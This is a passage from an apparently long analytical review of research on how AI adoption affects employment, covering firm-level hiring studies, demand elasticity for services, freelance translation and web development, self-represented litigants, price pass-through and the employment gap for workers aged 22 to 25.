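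Profile data are probably less accurate for small private firms, which do not publish headcounts that could be used to correct the figures. In a firm of 27 people, one missing profile lowers the measured headcount by almost 4 percent. Random errors would make the estimates less precise but would not create a 10 percent gap. The data could be biased if new staff at an exciting start-up announced their jobs immediately while people who left were slow to update their profiles. Revelio adjusts for such delays, but a general adjustment may not suit the fastest-growing firms.

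Even so, the type of record cannot be the main reason the studies conflict. The American and Copilot studies both use Revelio's data, but one found rapid growth and the other found less hiring. The two Danish studies also disagree, though they use the same payroll records. At the end of 2024, adopters were about 6 percent below trend in Bonin and colleagues' study, while Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out a change of more than 2 percent.

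Adoption dates probably explain some of the gap between the Danish studies. Every adopter in Bonin and colleagues' study had used AI by the end of 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard asked in late 2024 whether employers encouraged chatbot use, so their adopters include employers that had only just started to do so. The occupations they studied also include teaching, where employment depends more on the number of children than on how fast teachers can plan lessons.

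Detailed records affect what researchers can detect. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with firms' annual accounts, the margin of error ran from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 5 percent. Researchers using only those accounts would have found no clear effect.

### Heavy and light use

Kharazian and colleagues conclude that firms grow only if they invest enough in AI, because light spenders' headcount did not change. Light spending is too small to affect a whole firm, since $2.78 per employee a month would buy a $25 monthly subscription for only about one person in nine.

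The other studies do not show that heavier use leads to more jobs. The multinationals that bought Copilot usually gave it to most of their technical staff, and hired fewer people. Employment did not change at Danish workplaces that combined encouragement, training and their own chatbot. Heavy spending in the American study may therefore partly indicate a small, well-funded firm that was going to grow anyway.

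A firm's reason for using AI may matter more than how much it uses it. In a survey of 5,000 European firms by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, two-thirds said their employees used AI, but only about a quarter were investing in it. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), firms that used AI mainly to reduce labour costs tended to hire less and lay off more. Only 15 percent of firms using AI cited lower labour costs as a motive. None of the four studies of adopters records firms' motives, so a sample with more cost-cutters could show job losses while another showed growth.

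### Workers who find jobs elsewhere

Comparing adopters with other firms can also exaggerate the effect of AI when workers move between them. Suppose adopters and other firms each employ 1,000 people. The adopters hire 50 fewer people than they would have without AI, and the other firms hire all 50. Total employment is unchanged, but adopters now have 950 staff and the others 1,050, a gap of almost 10 percent. The error is smaller if adopters are a small part of the labour market, as they were in Denmark in 2023.

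Some evidence suggests that this happened in Denmark. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that the central bank found no clear effect on the country's total employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, takes this to mean that people whom adopters would have hired found jobs at other firms. Bonin and colleagues found that industries more exposed to AI had lost jobs, but they attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption. The rest came about because those industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

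The Copilot study may have the same problem, since firms still waiting for their review could have hired programmers whom the reviewed firms did not. Technical hiring fell 29 percent between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot caused about 19 percent of that fall if only the firms that adopted because of a review cut hiring, and about 51 percent if every adopter cut hiring by the same proportion. Even on the higher estimate, almost half of the fall had other causes, such as higher interest rates and too much hiring during the pandemic.

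### Commercial interests and newer tools

Two of the four studies come partly from companies with a stake in the subject. Ramp makes money when businesses spend, including on AI, and a finding that AI buyers grow faster could encourage more AI spending. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells Copilot. A finding that Copilot reduces hiring might appeal to customers who want to save money, but it could also turn programmers against the product. These interests are a reason to look closely at the methods, and the Copilot study's method is the stronger of the two.

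The tools in all four studies are also older and less capable than those firms can buy now. During the Copilot study, which ended in June 2025, the assistant mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Anthropic and Cursor, which make rival coding tools, launched versions for large companies only later that year. Most of the growth in AI use at Danish firms came from generating text and code. The American data run until February 2026 and include spending on coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming tasks on their own. But effects two years after adoption can be measured only for firms that had adopted by February 2024, and those firms began with earlier tools.

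The studies therefore cannot show how firms respond to agents that work for hours without help. Raymond and Dillon expect that such agents could replace more junior work and perhaps some senior work. They also think firms may start hiring juniors again if AI does less than managers hoped, or if too few junior staff are gaining the experience to replace senior ones.

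## How strongly demand responds where AI does the work

Economists could predict some of the differences between AI adopters if they knew how much more customers buy when a service gets cheaper. Bessen estimated this elasticity for cloth, steel and cars from a century or more of records. For the services that AI now affects, the records cover only a few years, and AI changes both prices and what customers want from people.

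### Why prices and sales alone mislead

Dividing the percentage change in sales by the percentage change in price can misstate the elasticity, because sales also change for other reasons. The table shows two made-up firms that both cut their prices by 10 percent.

| | Translation agency | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| True price elasticity | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the price cut on sales | +15% | +5% |
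| Change in demand for other reasons | −20% | +20% |
| Sales that an economist observes | −8% | +26% |
| Elasticity from simple division | −0.8 | 2.6 |

The agency's price cut brought in work, but the agency also lost a fifth of its demand because clients began to use chatbots. Dividing the percentage change in sales by the percentage change in price therefore makes it look as if people buy less translation when it gets cheaper. The software firm's customers had bigger budgets that year, so the same calculation makes their demand look five times as elastic as it is.

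According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, businesses that were short of credit after the 2008 financial crisis gave less work to law firms and relied more on their own lawyers, and law firms' prices rose more slowly. Because demand fell at the same time as price growth slowed, we can't tell from these figures how clients respond to a lower price.

To measure how strongly demand responds to price, economists need a price change unrelated to changes in demand. An accounting firm could offer a service at $100 to 1,000 randomly chosen clients and at $90 to 1,000 others. If 200 buy at the higher price and 230 at the lower one, a 10 percent price cut has raised sales by 15 percent, an elasticity of 1.5. This figure includes clients won from rivals. To estimate the elasticity for accounting as a whole, economists need prices that differ between whole markets, for instance because one state taxes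 accounting and its neighbour does not.

Measuring how demand responds to price also requires the product to stay the same. In one month of 2026, software added more than 0.15 percentage points to annual US consumer price inflation. Since software makes up a little over 1 percent of consumer spending, its measured price must have risen by more than 10 percent in a year. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond cites research suggesting that part of this rise is a measurement error, because the index does not adjust for quality and may count new AI features as a price increase. Anyone who used this index to estimate demand for software could therefore mistake quality improvements for price increases.

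### OpenAI's estimates from a language model

Because data were scarce, OpenAI asked one of its own models, GPT-5.4, to estimate how demand would respond to lower prices in more than 900 occupations (Richmond 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework*). For each occupation, the model received a list of tasks from a US government database and estimated how much more customers would buy over the next two to three years if the price of the occupation's output fell by 10 percent and its quality stayed the same.

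The model's estimated elasticity was 0.8 for home health aides and housekeeping cleaners, 0.7 for childcare workers, and between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers. Graphic designers and software developers had some of the highest estimates, on a chart whose scale ends at 1.8. Richmond combined these estimates with measures of how much of the work AI could do and whether the job needs a person for legal, personal or physical reasons.

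| Group | Share of US jobs | Reason for the grouping | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, little need for a person, weak or uncertain demand response | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | AI can do much of the work, a person is needed, weak demand response | +0.3 points |
| Grow with AI | 12% | AI can do much of the work, strong demand response | +0.3 points |
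| Less immediate change | 46% | No single outcome stands out | +0.6 points |

The estimated elasticities largely determine which exposed jobs fall into the growing group. If the estimates are too high, some of the 12 percent in that group belongs in the first two. Unemployment data do not yet help test the estimates, because unemployment rose equally in all three exposed groups and by more in the fourth.

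The model's answers summarize what people have written about each occupation, so they are useful for ranking occupations consistently and choosing which to study first, but they are not measurements. Richmond calls them "largely consistent" with published research, but one of the published estimates used for comparison, 0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin, is about twice the model's figure. That estimate also seems to concern schools' demand for teachers rather than families' demand for teaching. The model's training data may include the same research, so agreement would not be an independent check.

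The model was also asked only about a 10 percent price cut at constant quality, which is narrower than the change AI may bring. Its answer is little evidence of how demand would respond if a service's price fell by half, or if customers could do the work themselves with AI. Richmond acknowledges that very large cost reductions could outweigh the response of demand, and calls elasticity the "least directly observed" part of the framework.

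OpenAI sells the technology whose effects it is assessing, which is a reason to be careful with its more reassuring results. But the framework isn't especially favorable to AI, since it puts 42 percent of jobs in groups that may lose staff and only 12 percent in the group that may gain them.

### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

Freelance websites should show a response to AI early, because clients buy one project at a time and can stop at any time. In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) followed freelancers on a large site from May 2022 to October 2023. They compared translators and web developers with similar freelancers in construction design, where ChatGPT was of little use.

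After ChatGPT's release, translators took 9.0 percent fewer projects and earned 29.7 percent less. Web developers took 6.4 percent more projects and earned 66.5 percent more.

Qiao and colleagues use a model to explain the contrast. In it, AI lowers both the cost to a freelancer of doing a project and the amount clients will pay a person, because some clients can use AI instead. Suppose a project costs a freelancer $100 in time, and each improvement in AI saves $10 of that. If an improvement lowers what clients will pay by $4, freelancers can charge less and get more work. If a later improvement lowers it by $15, they lose work. Qiao and colleagues call the point where freelancers go from gaining work to losing it the inflection point, and think that ChatGPT had passed it for translation but not for web development.

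The size of the earnings figures should be treated with caution because freelancers took no project in about four-fifths of the monthly records. The analysis uses the logarithm of earnings, which is undefined at zero, so researchers usually add $1 to earnings before taking the logarithm. With that adjustment, a web developer who goes from no work to a typical $600 project moves up by 6.4 on the log scale. If 6 more developers in every 100 found such a project in a given month, the average would rise by about 0.38, which would look like a 47 percent rise in earnings even if pay per project had not changed. The 66.5 percent figure may therefore mostly reflect more people finding some work, and it is weak evidence about prices.

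The comparison group also raises doubts about the web developers' gain. Nine of the eleven other kinds of freelance work that Qiao and colleagues examined grew relative to construction design. Photographers' projects rose by about 24 percent, more than web developers' did, although ChatGPT cannot take photographs. Construction designers were probably losing work for a reason unrelated to ChatGPT, such as high interest rates, which would make the other groups look better by comparison.

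*Who Is AI Replacing?* also fits this reading. It found that, within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to posts for work that requires manual skills. The evidence that translators did worse than web developers is therefore stronger than the evidence that web developers gained.

The Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* summarises research on more than 3 million posts, in which translation work also fell, by 30 percent for Western languages and about 20 percent for others. Requests for "About Us" pages fell by half. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that freelancers in highly affected occupations lost both work and earnings.

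Few studies follow prices. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared the budgets clients posted for programming and text projects and found no clear change in the gap between them. If text work had become much cheaper relative to programming, the gap should have widened. Clients seem to have left because they had an alternative, so an elasticity calculated from the fall in volume would not measure their response to price. But average budgets also depend on which projects clients still post. If small, cheap projects disappear first, the average can hold steady while the price of any given piece of writing falls.

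Later data on developers are mixed. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and the freelance site Upwork, found that web development's share of posts fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any category. Mobile development had the largest gain, 2.27 points. Their combined share barely changed, so clients may have moved from websites to apps.

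Chin and colleagues also compared 63 kinds of freelance work with what people do in ChatGPT. In 43 of them, the share of Upwork posts changed as would be expected if ChatGPT were replacing freelancers, falling for work that people often do in ChatGPT and rising for work they rarely do there. The other 20 went the opposite way. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of ChatGPT conversations in the sample, but only about 1.3 percent of Upwork posts by early 2026.

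The report's most hopeful result concerns projects that involve AI, such as adding a chatbot to an app. Their fixed budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other posts in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, so clients bought more labour at almost the same hourly rate.

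Chin and colleagues suggest that cheaper work may encourage clients to attempt bigger projects, which would be a response to price. But clients may equally turn to AI when they already have a big project, or want a chatbot because their competitors have one. Both companies also gain if businesses believe that AI and freelancers work well together.

### Software and legal work

The case for elastic demand is strongest in software. TPRI (2026), Bessen's research group, argues that if a given amount of software takes fewer developers to produce and the number of developers still rises, demand must be growing faster than productivity. This follows from the headcount identity, but it doesn't show that lower prices caused the growth. A boom in spending on AI products would also raise the number of developers, and that boom could end while productivity kept rising.

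Some firms want fewer programmers. Raymond and Dillon found that technical job advertisements and hiring both fell after firms' contract reviews made Copilot easier to buy. The advertisements stayed up for as long as before, which suggests that the firms had fewer vacancies rather than more trouble filling them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines the possibility that customers may also write their own programs instead of buying them.

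Economists disagree about AI's net effect on software jobs. In an Indeed survey of more than 120 labour economists, reported by CIO Dive, about one in five named software development as the role most likely to lose jobs to AI, more than named accounting or administrative work. Thirteen expected AI to add software jobs.

US courts offer something closer to a test of how people respond when legal work takes less effort. Chatbots make it easier to write a complaint, so more people should sue without a lawyer. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, studied federal civil cases, excluding those of prisoners. The share with at least one party who had no lawyer had stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades, but rose from 11.6 percent in the 2022 fiscal year to 16.8 percent in 2025.

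Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, used prisoners' cases as the comparison, since most prisoners already represented themselves. Relative to those cases, self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The number of non-prisoner cases involving a self-represented party nearly doubled, from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer grew by 21 percent. Households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services also stayed above its pre-pandemic trend.

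Demand for lawsuits seems to respond strongly to the cost of bringing one. Litigants and their chatbots do much of the extra work, but the people they sue may have to hire lawyers. Mabry made a similar point in the 1970s in *A Note on the Elasticity of Demand for Legal Services*. If a 10 percent price cut leads clients to buy 8 percent more legal work, and their opponents' replies add another 4 percent, the elasticity is 1.2 instead of 0.8. Mabry did not measure this effect. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate a price elasticity because nobody recorded what the chatbot's help was worth to each litigant.

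Upwork's posts show volumes for accounting and customer support without a matching change in price. In the year to early 2026, the share for accounting and bookkeeping fell 0.16 percentage points, and the share for customer service and technical support rose 0.11. Changes this small could have many causes.

### Whether customers get the saving

Even very elastic demand adds no sales if firms keep the savings from AI instead of lowering prices. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared prices in the industries that used AI most with prices in the rest, before and after the start of 2022, using data on 61 private industries. Output prices in the AI-intensive industries grew by about 2.3 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with 5.6 percent elsewhere. After adjusting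 for earlier differences between the two groups, the gap was about 2 percentage points a year.

Generative AI probably doesn't explain much of that gap, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Fuel and material prices also surged that year, and that affects a factory far more than a software publisher. Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim. They got similar results when they defined AI-intensive industries by their use of AI in 2018, but those industries probably also burn little fuel.

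Their data contain weak evidence that firms kept part of any saving. In the AI-intensive industries, labour's share of the value of output fell from 35.8 to 34.5 percent, while capital's share, which includes profit, rose from 27.1 to 28.5 percent.

Freelancers may have less choice about passing savings on to clients. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. When clients use the same tools, they know how little time the work now takes, and "the faster time becomes the basis for the price". Freelancers could then end up passing on nearly all of the savings.

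By contrast, hourly rates at the largest American law firms rose by about 9 percent in 2025, while billable hours at a sample of 50 of them grew by only 0.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues show how cheaper alternatives could push prices up. In their model, a firm's most profitable margin over cost is 1 divided by the average share of its work that it loses for each extra dollar on its hourly rate. If an expensive firm loses 0.4 percent of its routine work and 0.2 percent of its most sensitive work per extra dollar, losing routine work to cheaper alternatives lowers that average and raises the most profitable margin.

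| | Before cheaper firms improve | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work as a share of the firm's hours | 50% | 25% |
| Average loss of work per extra dollar | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| Margin over cost | $333 | $400 |
| Hourly rate, if an hour costs the firm $600 | $933 | $1,000 |

The firm raises its rate by 7 percent although its costs have not changed, because the clients who cared most about price have left. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the actual increase, since clients were moving routine work to cheaper firms long before ChatGPT. The average rate can also rise when clients take low-priced work elsewhere, even if nobody pays more for the same service. But the example shows why we cannot assume that AI lowers the price of every service it affects.

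### When price is not the obstacle

Some customers would not buy more however far the price fell. OpenAI's instructions to its model list reasons such as emergencies, legal mandates, fixed staffing rules, public budgets, insurance reimbursement and licensing. A company that must have one audit a year will not buy two just because audits get cheaper. In medical imaging, a doctor usually decides whether a patient needs a scan and an insurer often pays for it, so cheaper readings may not lead to more scans unless the doctor or insurer changes the rules.

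A buyer with a fixed budget responds to a price cut differently depending on whether it must spend the whole budget on the service. If a city council must spend $100,000 a year on translation, a 10 percent price cut lets it buy 11 percent more, an elasticity of about 1. If the council only needs its usual leaflets translated, it buys the same amount as before and spends the saving on something else.

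Clients can also refuse the cheaper service. Zhang and colleagues note that some forbid their law firms to use AI on certain matters because they worry about confidentiality and mistakes. AI saves those clients nothing on those matters. Legal rules can also require human work. In most US jurisdictions, a person must still certify a court reporter's transcript.

Customers' own time may be the most common limit on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. Rutt, in *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, gives the example of a manufacturer with 50 staff that has never ordered custom software because nobody there can specify what it should do or manage the project. Suppose a program costs $10,000 and takes $15,000 worth of staff time. A 10 percent cut in the developer's price then lowers the total cost by only 4 percent. If the manufacturer's demand has an elasticity of 1.5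 with respect to the total cost, its elasticity with respect to the developer's price is only 0.6.

The court data show the same limit, with easier writing increasing demand only where writing had been the obstacle. Self-representation rose most in cases that require a lot of writing. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26 percent before 2023 to 38 percent in 2025. In California's small-claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear, filings did not rise.

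### The break-even for software and translation

The break-even elasticity is 1 divided by the product of pass-through and labour's share of cost. The table applies this formula to software, using two labour shares. The 35 percent figure is roughly labour's share of output in Highfill and Samuels's AI-intensive industries, used here as a stand-in for its share of cost. The 80 percent figure is an assumption for a small studio that writes programs to order.

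| Labour's share of cost | Customers get the whole saving | Customers get half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 35% | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The top figure on OpenAI's chart, 1.8, is a generous guess at the elasticity for software. At that elasticity, the studio would add staff if it passed on at least 70 percent of its saving. The firm with a 35 percent labour share would cut staff even if it passed on everything. A 10 percent productivity gain would raise its sales by 6.3 percent and reduce its jobs by 3.7 percent. If it also shifted some work from other inputs to its staff, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would cut only about half a percent of its jobs. Over a longer period, in which its other costs fell by the same proportion, the break-even elasticity would return to 1 and the same demand would add about 8 percent to its jobs. For software, then, whether a firm adds or cuts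 jobs depends as much on its costs and pricing as on the elasticity.

A freelance translator has almost no costs besides time, and clients who know how fast AI works may demand the whole saving as a lower price. If clients still want a person, the break-even elasticity is therefore close to 1, which looks much easier to reach. Suppose, however, that AI makes translators 20 percent more productive and a fifth of the work goes to chatbots. Demand from the remaining clients would then need an elasticity of about 2.2 to keep every translator employed, or about 3 if 30 percent of the work left. The observed falls of 20 to 30 percent in freelance translation already include any extra work that lower prices brought in, so the loss to chatbots may have been larger.

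## Whether the outcome depends on which tasks AI takes over

Cheaper translation brings translators more work only if clients still want a person to do part of it. If the task view is right, employment should hold up where AI helps people with their work and fall where AI can do the work alone. Economists have begun to test this prediction across American industries, companies and age groups.

### Industries with different mixes of occupations

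*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) uses official records that cover nearly all US employers. Johnston and Makridis scored each industry in each state by how much of its work AI could do, based on the occupations it employed before the pandemic. The oil industry in Texas, for example, has a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the oil industry in Oklahoma. They then tested whether industries with higher scores grew faster, after controlling for changes that affected a whole state or a whole national industry in a given year.

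Industries with exposure to AI one standard deviation higher produced 7 percent more. Employment rose by 4 percent where AI probably needs a person to work with it, but did not clearly change where AI can work alone.

The contrast fits the task view, but the effects begin in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to existing business tools, such as Jasper for marketing copy and GitHub Copilot for programming. But the business version of Copilot went on sale only around the end of 2022, and few firms seem to have introduced generative AI before then. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) searched the job advertisements of 281,111 US firms from late 2021 onwards. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month placed their first advertisement for someone to bring generative AI into the business.

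Early users of AI were probably too few to have raised output by several percent. The economy was also recovering from the pandemic in 2021, and industries with many programmers and writers had the advantage of being able to work from home. Johnston and Makridis's method removes the effect of that advantage only if it helped an industry equally in every state. Their results are therefore better evidence that industries with many exposed jobs grew than that AI caused the growth.

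By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with about 10 percent more output, 3.9 percent more jobs and a 4.8 percent higher wage bill. An industry can therefore hire more people and still pay workers a smaller share of what it produces. For an industry that produces $100 of output and pays $60 of it in wages, these increases would add $10 to output and $2.88 to wages, lowering labour's share of income from 60 to about 57 percent. Makridis and Johnston put the fall at five percentage points, but their own figures imply about three.

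The extra jobs appeared mostly in states where workers changed employers often before AI arrived. In states with low turnover, exposure to AI had essentially no effect on employment. Which tasks AI took over therefore did not alone determine the result, although high-turnover states may have been growing for other reasons.

### Occupations inside companies that build AI

Industry figures include new firms and closures, so they can't show what an adopter does with its own staff. Hampole and colleagues tested their model, which separates average exposure from its concentration in a few tasks, on data from 2014 to 2023 for US public companies. They used a language model to identify each company's uses of AI from the online job descriptions of staff who build AI systems, then matched those uses to official lists of occupational tasks. Accountants at JPMorgan Chase, for example, are exposed to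 the bank's fraud-detection systems, and purchasing managers at Walmart to its forecasting and pricing systems.

Companies wanted less human skill in the tasks that their AI could do. If one task in an occupation was one standard deviation more exposed to AI than another, the company's job advertisements for that occupation mentioned the skills related to the more exposed task about 2 percent less over the next five years.

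To allow for selection, Hampole and colleagues used the same kind of instrument as Babina and colleagues, based on the universities where companies had long recruited. The table shows the effects they estimated over five years.

| One standard deviation more of | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| AI use across the company | Revenue growth +9.7 points, employment growth +6.8 points |
| Average exposure of an occupation's tasks | Occupation's share of the company's staff −14.5% |
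| Concentration of that exposure in a few tasks | Occupation's share of the company's staff +7.5% |

When an occupation is one standard deviation higher on both exposure measures, its share of a company's staff falls by about 7 percent. If the company also grows by 6.8 percent, the number of people in that occupation barely changes. This result is approximate because the estimates come from separate calculations. It may explain why studies of whole occupations found so little effect from early AI, even though AI was replacing people in particular tasks.

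Some occupations still grew or shrank relative to the average. On that measure, legal jobs grew by 7.6 percent, because early AI could do little of the work and the companies that employed lawyers were growing. Business and financial jobs fell by 2.2 percent. AI could do almost none of the tasks in preparing and serving food, but those jobs fell by 4.6 percent because restaurants and caterers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly than companies that did.

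AI accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in occupations' employment growth. Roughly half of that came from the tasks AI could do and half from the growth of the companies that used it.

These are comparisons between occupations, so they cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. The data also largely predate generative AI, which can draft contracts and search case law, so lawyers may not fare as well this time.

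### Workers aged 22 to 25

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* a relative decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Their August 2026 revision uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP through June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed each age group from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

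Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. About half of this gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, such as manual work and care, and the rest from the fall in exposed ones. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

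Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, so their employment gap comes from firms hiring fewer of them. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

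Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Anthropic's Claude models to distinguish uses of AI that replace people from uses that assist them. Anthropic had used Claude to classify whether the user in each conversation handed over a task or worked on it with the model. The table shows how employment changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in occupations with one standard deviation more of each kind of use.

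| Age | More use that replaces people | More use that assists people |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (could be due to chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (could be due to chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (could be due to chance) | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% (could be due to chance) | +1.5% |

Later records of Claude use gave similar results, which support the task view and indicate that the tasks AI takes over belong mostly to beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and learn from textbooks, while experienced workers rely more on what they have learned through practice. One weakness of the usage records is that people who ask Claude for help may not work in the occupation concerned. For example, a tenant's question about a lease counts towards the exposure of lawyers.

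This result is compatible with Johnston and Makridis's finding that jobs did not clearly fall where AI can work alone. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an industry's staff, a 19 percent shortfall among them lowers its total employment by only about 2 percent, which the industry could easily make up by growing.

### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) and other critics suggest that higher rates, rather than AI, could explain weak entry-level hiring. The pandemic also disrupted young graduates' education, and many jobs exposed to AI moved to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect, using only firms present in the data since 2018.

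| Occupations compared | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| All | −17.9 points |
| Similar sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Similar amount of remote work | −15.2 points |
| Similar share of graduates | −9.1 points (weak evidence) |
| Similar in all three | −8.0 points (could be due to chance) |

Interest rates hardly matter in this test. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the test measures sensitivity using rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect of rates on office jobs.

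Education is a more serious objection, because comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect jobs because they rely on graduates, since AI is best at what schools and universities teach. If so, the comparison removes part of AI's effect along with the effect of education. They therefore treat the two figures as a range. The larger is right if education mainly indicates work that AI can do, and the smaller if graduates' jobs suffered for some other reason. They also find a gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, which worse schooling for graduates cannot easily explain.

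The third objection is that exposed jobs were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in these jobs rose about 13 points relative to less exposed jobs early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and then fell back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that it had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. A correction of the pandemic boom should have stopped there, but relative employment fell about 17 more points. This rules out a simple correction, but not a slower decline in demand for junior office staff that the boom had interrupted.

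Economists disagree about how much of AI's apparent effect on junior hiring is due to remote work. Some, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method as closely as they could to payroll records and still found an effect of AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the different data.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps, above 20 points, for professional, information and financial firms. Their results differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it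 weights the survey. Entry-level jobs may also have moved to young firms that the payroll sample leaves out.

Summarizing their revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method used. They describe the employment gap for young workers without claiming to prove that AI caused it. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, occupations exposed to AI may also differ from others in how much they over-hired during the pandemic, depend on immigrant workers or suffer from tariffs.

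### Junior staff at firms that adopt generative AI

Comparing adopters with other firms avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on exposure alone. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025. These firms averaged 546 staff, compared with 108 at the other firms, and more than half were in information or professional services.

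Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell about 9 percent at adopters relative to the others within six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. Adopters' junior hiring fell much more than their junior departures did. Raymond and Dillon similarly found that firms hired fewer junior engineers after buying Copilot, but not fewer experienced ones.

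Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked for the mechanism in job advertisements. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior staff, relative to other firms' advertisements, but not in those for senior staff. The evidence for this decline is fairly weak by itself, but the difference between junior and senior advertisements is somewhat clearer. They found little sign that juniors were taking over seniors' work, which AI might have made possible by helping beginners more than experts.

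Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, but most of the adopters did not advertise for an AI specialist until after the middle of that year. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those firms overestimated AI, the fall could be temporary. But many adopters are technology companies, which were also correcting their pandemic hiring at the time.

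Hosseini and Lichtinger offer three replies:

- The fall remains when they compare firms only within the same industry.
- When they line up firms by the date of their first AI advertisement, juniors show no unusual trend in the two years before it and a fall of about 8 percent in the two years after.
- Junior employment at adopters had not responded differently from that at other firms to earlier surprises in interest rates.

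The second reply is the strongest, because an industry-wide correction would not normally follow the date each firm advertised. But a firm may have planned to hire an AI specialist and fewer juniors together, for example because it wanted a smaller, more senior staff.

Firms also change what the remaining jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model score the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. The average advertisement came to contain less work that AI can do. From the third quarter of 2023, about 52 percent of this decline came from firms advertising different jobs, 39.5 percent from firms rewriting the tasks in similar jobs, and the rest from the two combined. For senior jobs, firms mainly changed which jobs they advertised. For junior jobs they also rewrote the tasks, so counts of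 junior jobs probably miss part of the change. Some of the decline may have causes other than AI, since the study had no group of unaffected firms for comparison.

### Growing with fewer juniors

A firm can expand while closing entry-level jobs if its sales grow and AI takes over juniors' tasks. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has 40 juniors who prepare accounts and 60 seniors who check them and advise clients. AI lets each junior prepare 60 percent more accounts but does not speed up the seniors.

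| | Before AI | After, with the same sales | After, with 20% more sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of accounts a week | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Juniors | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Seniors | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| Total staff | 100 | 85 | 102 |

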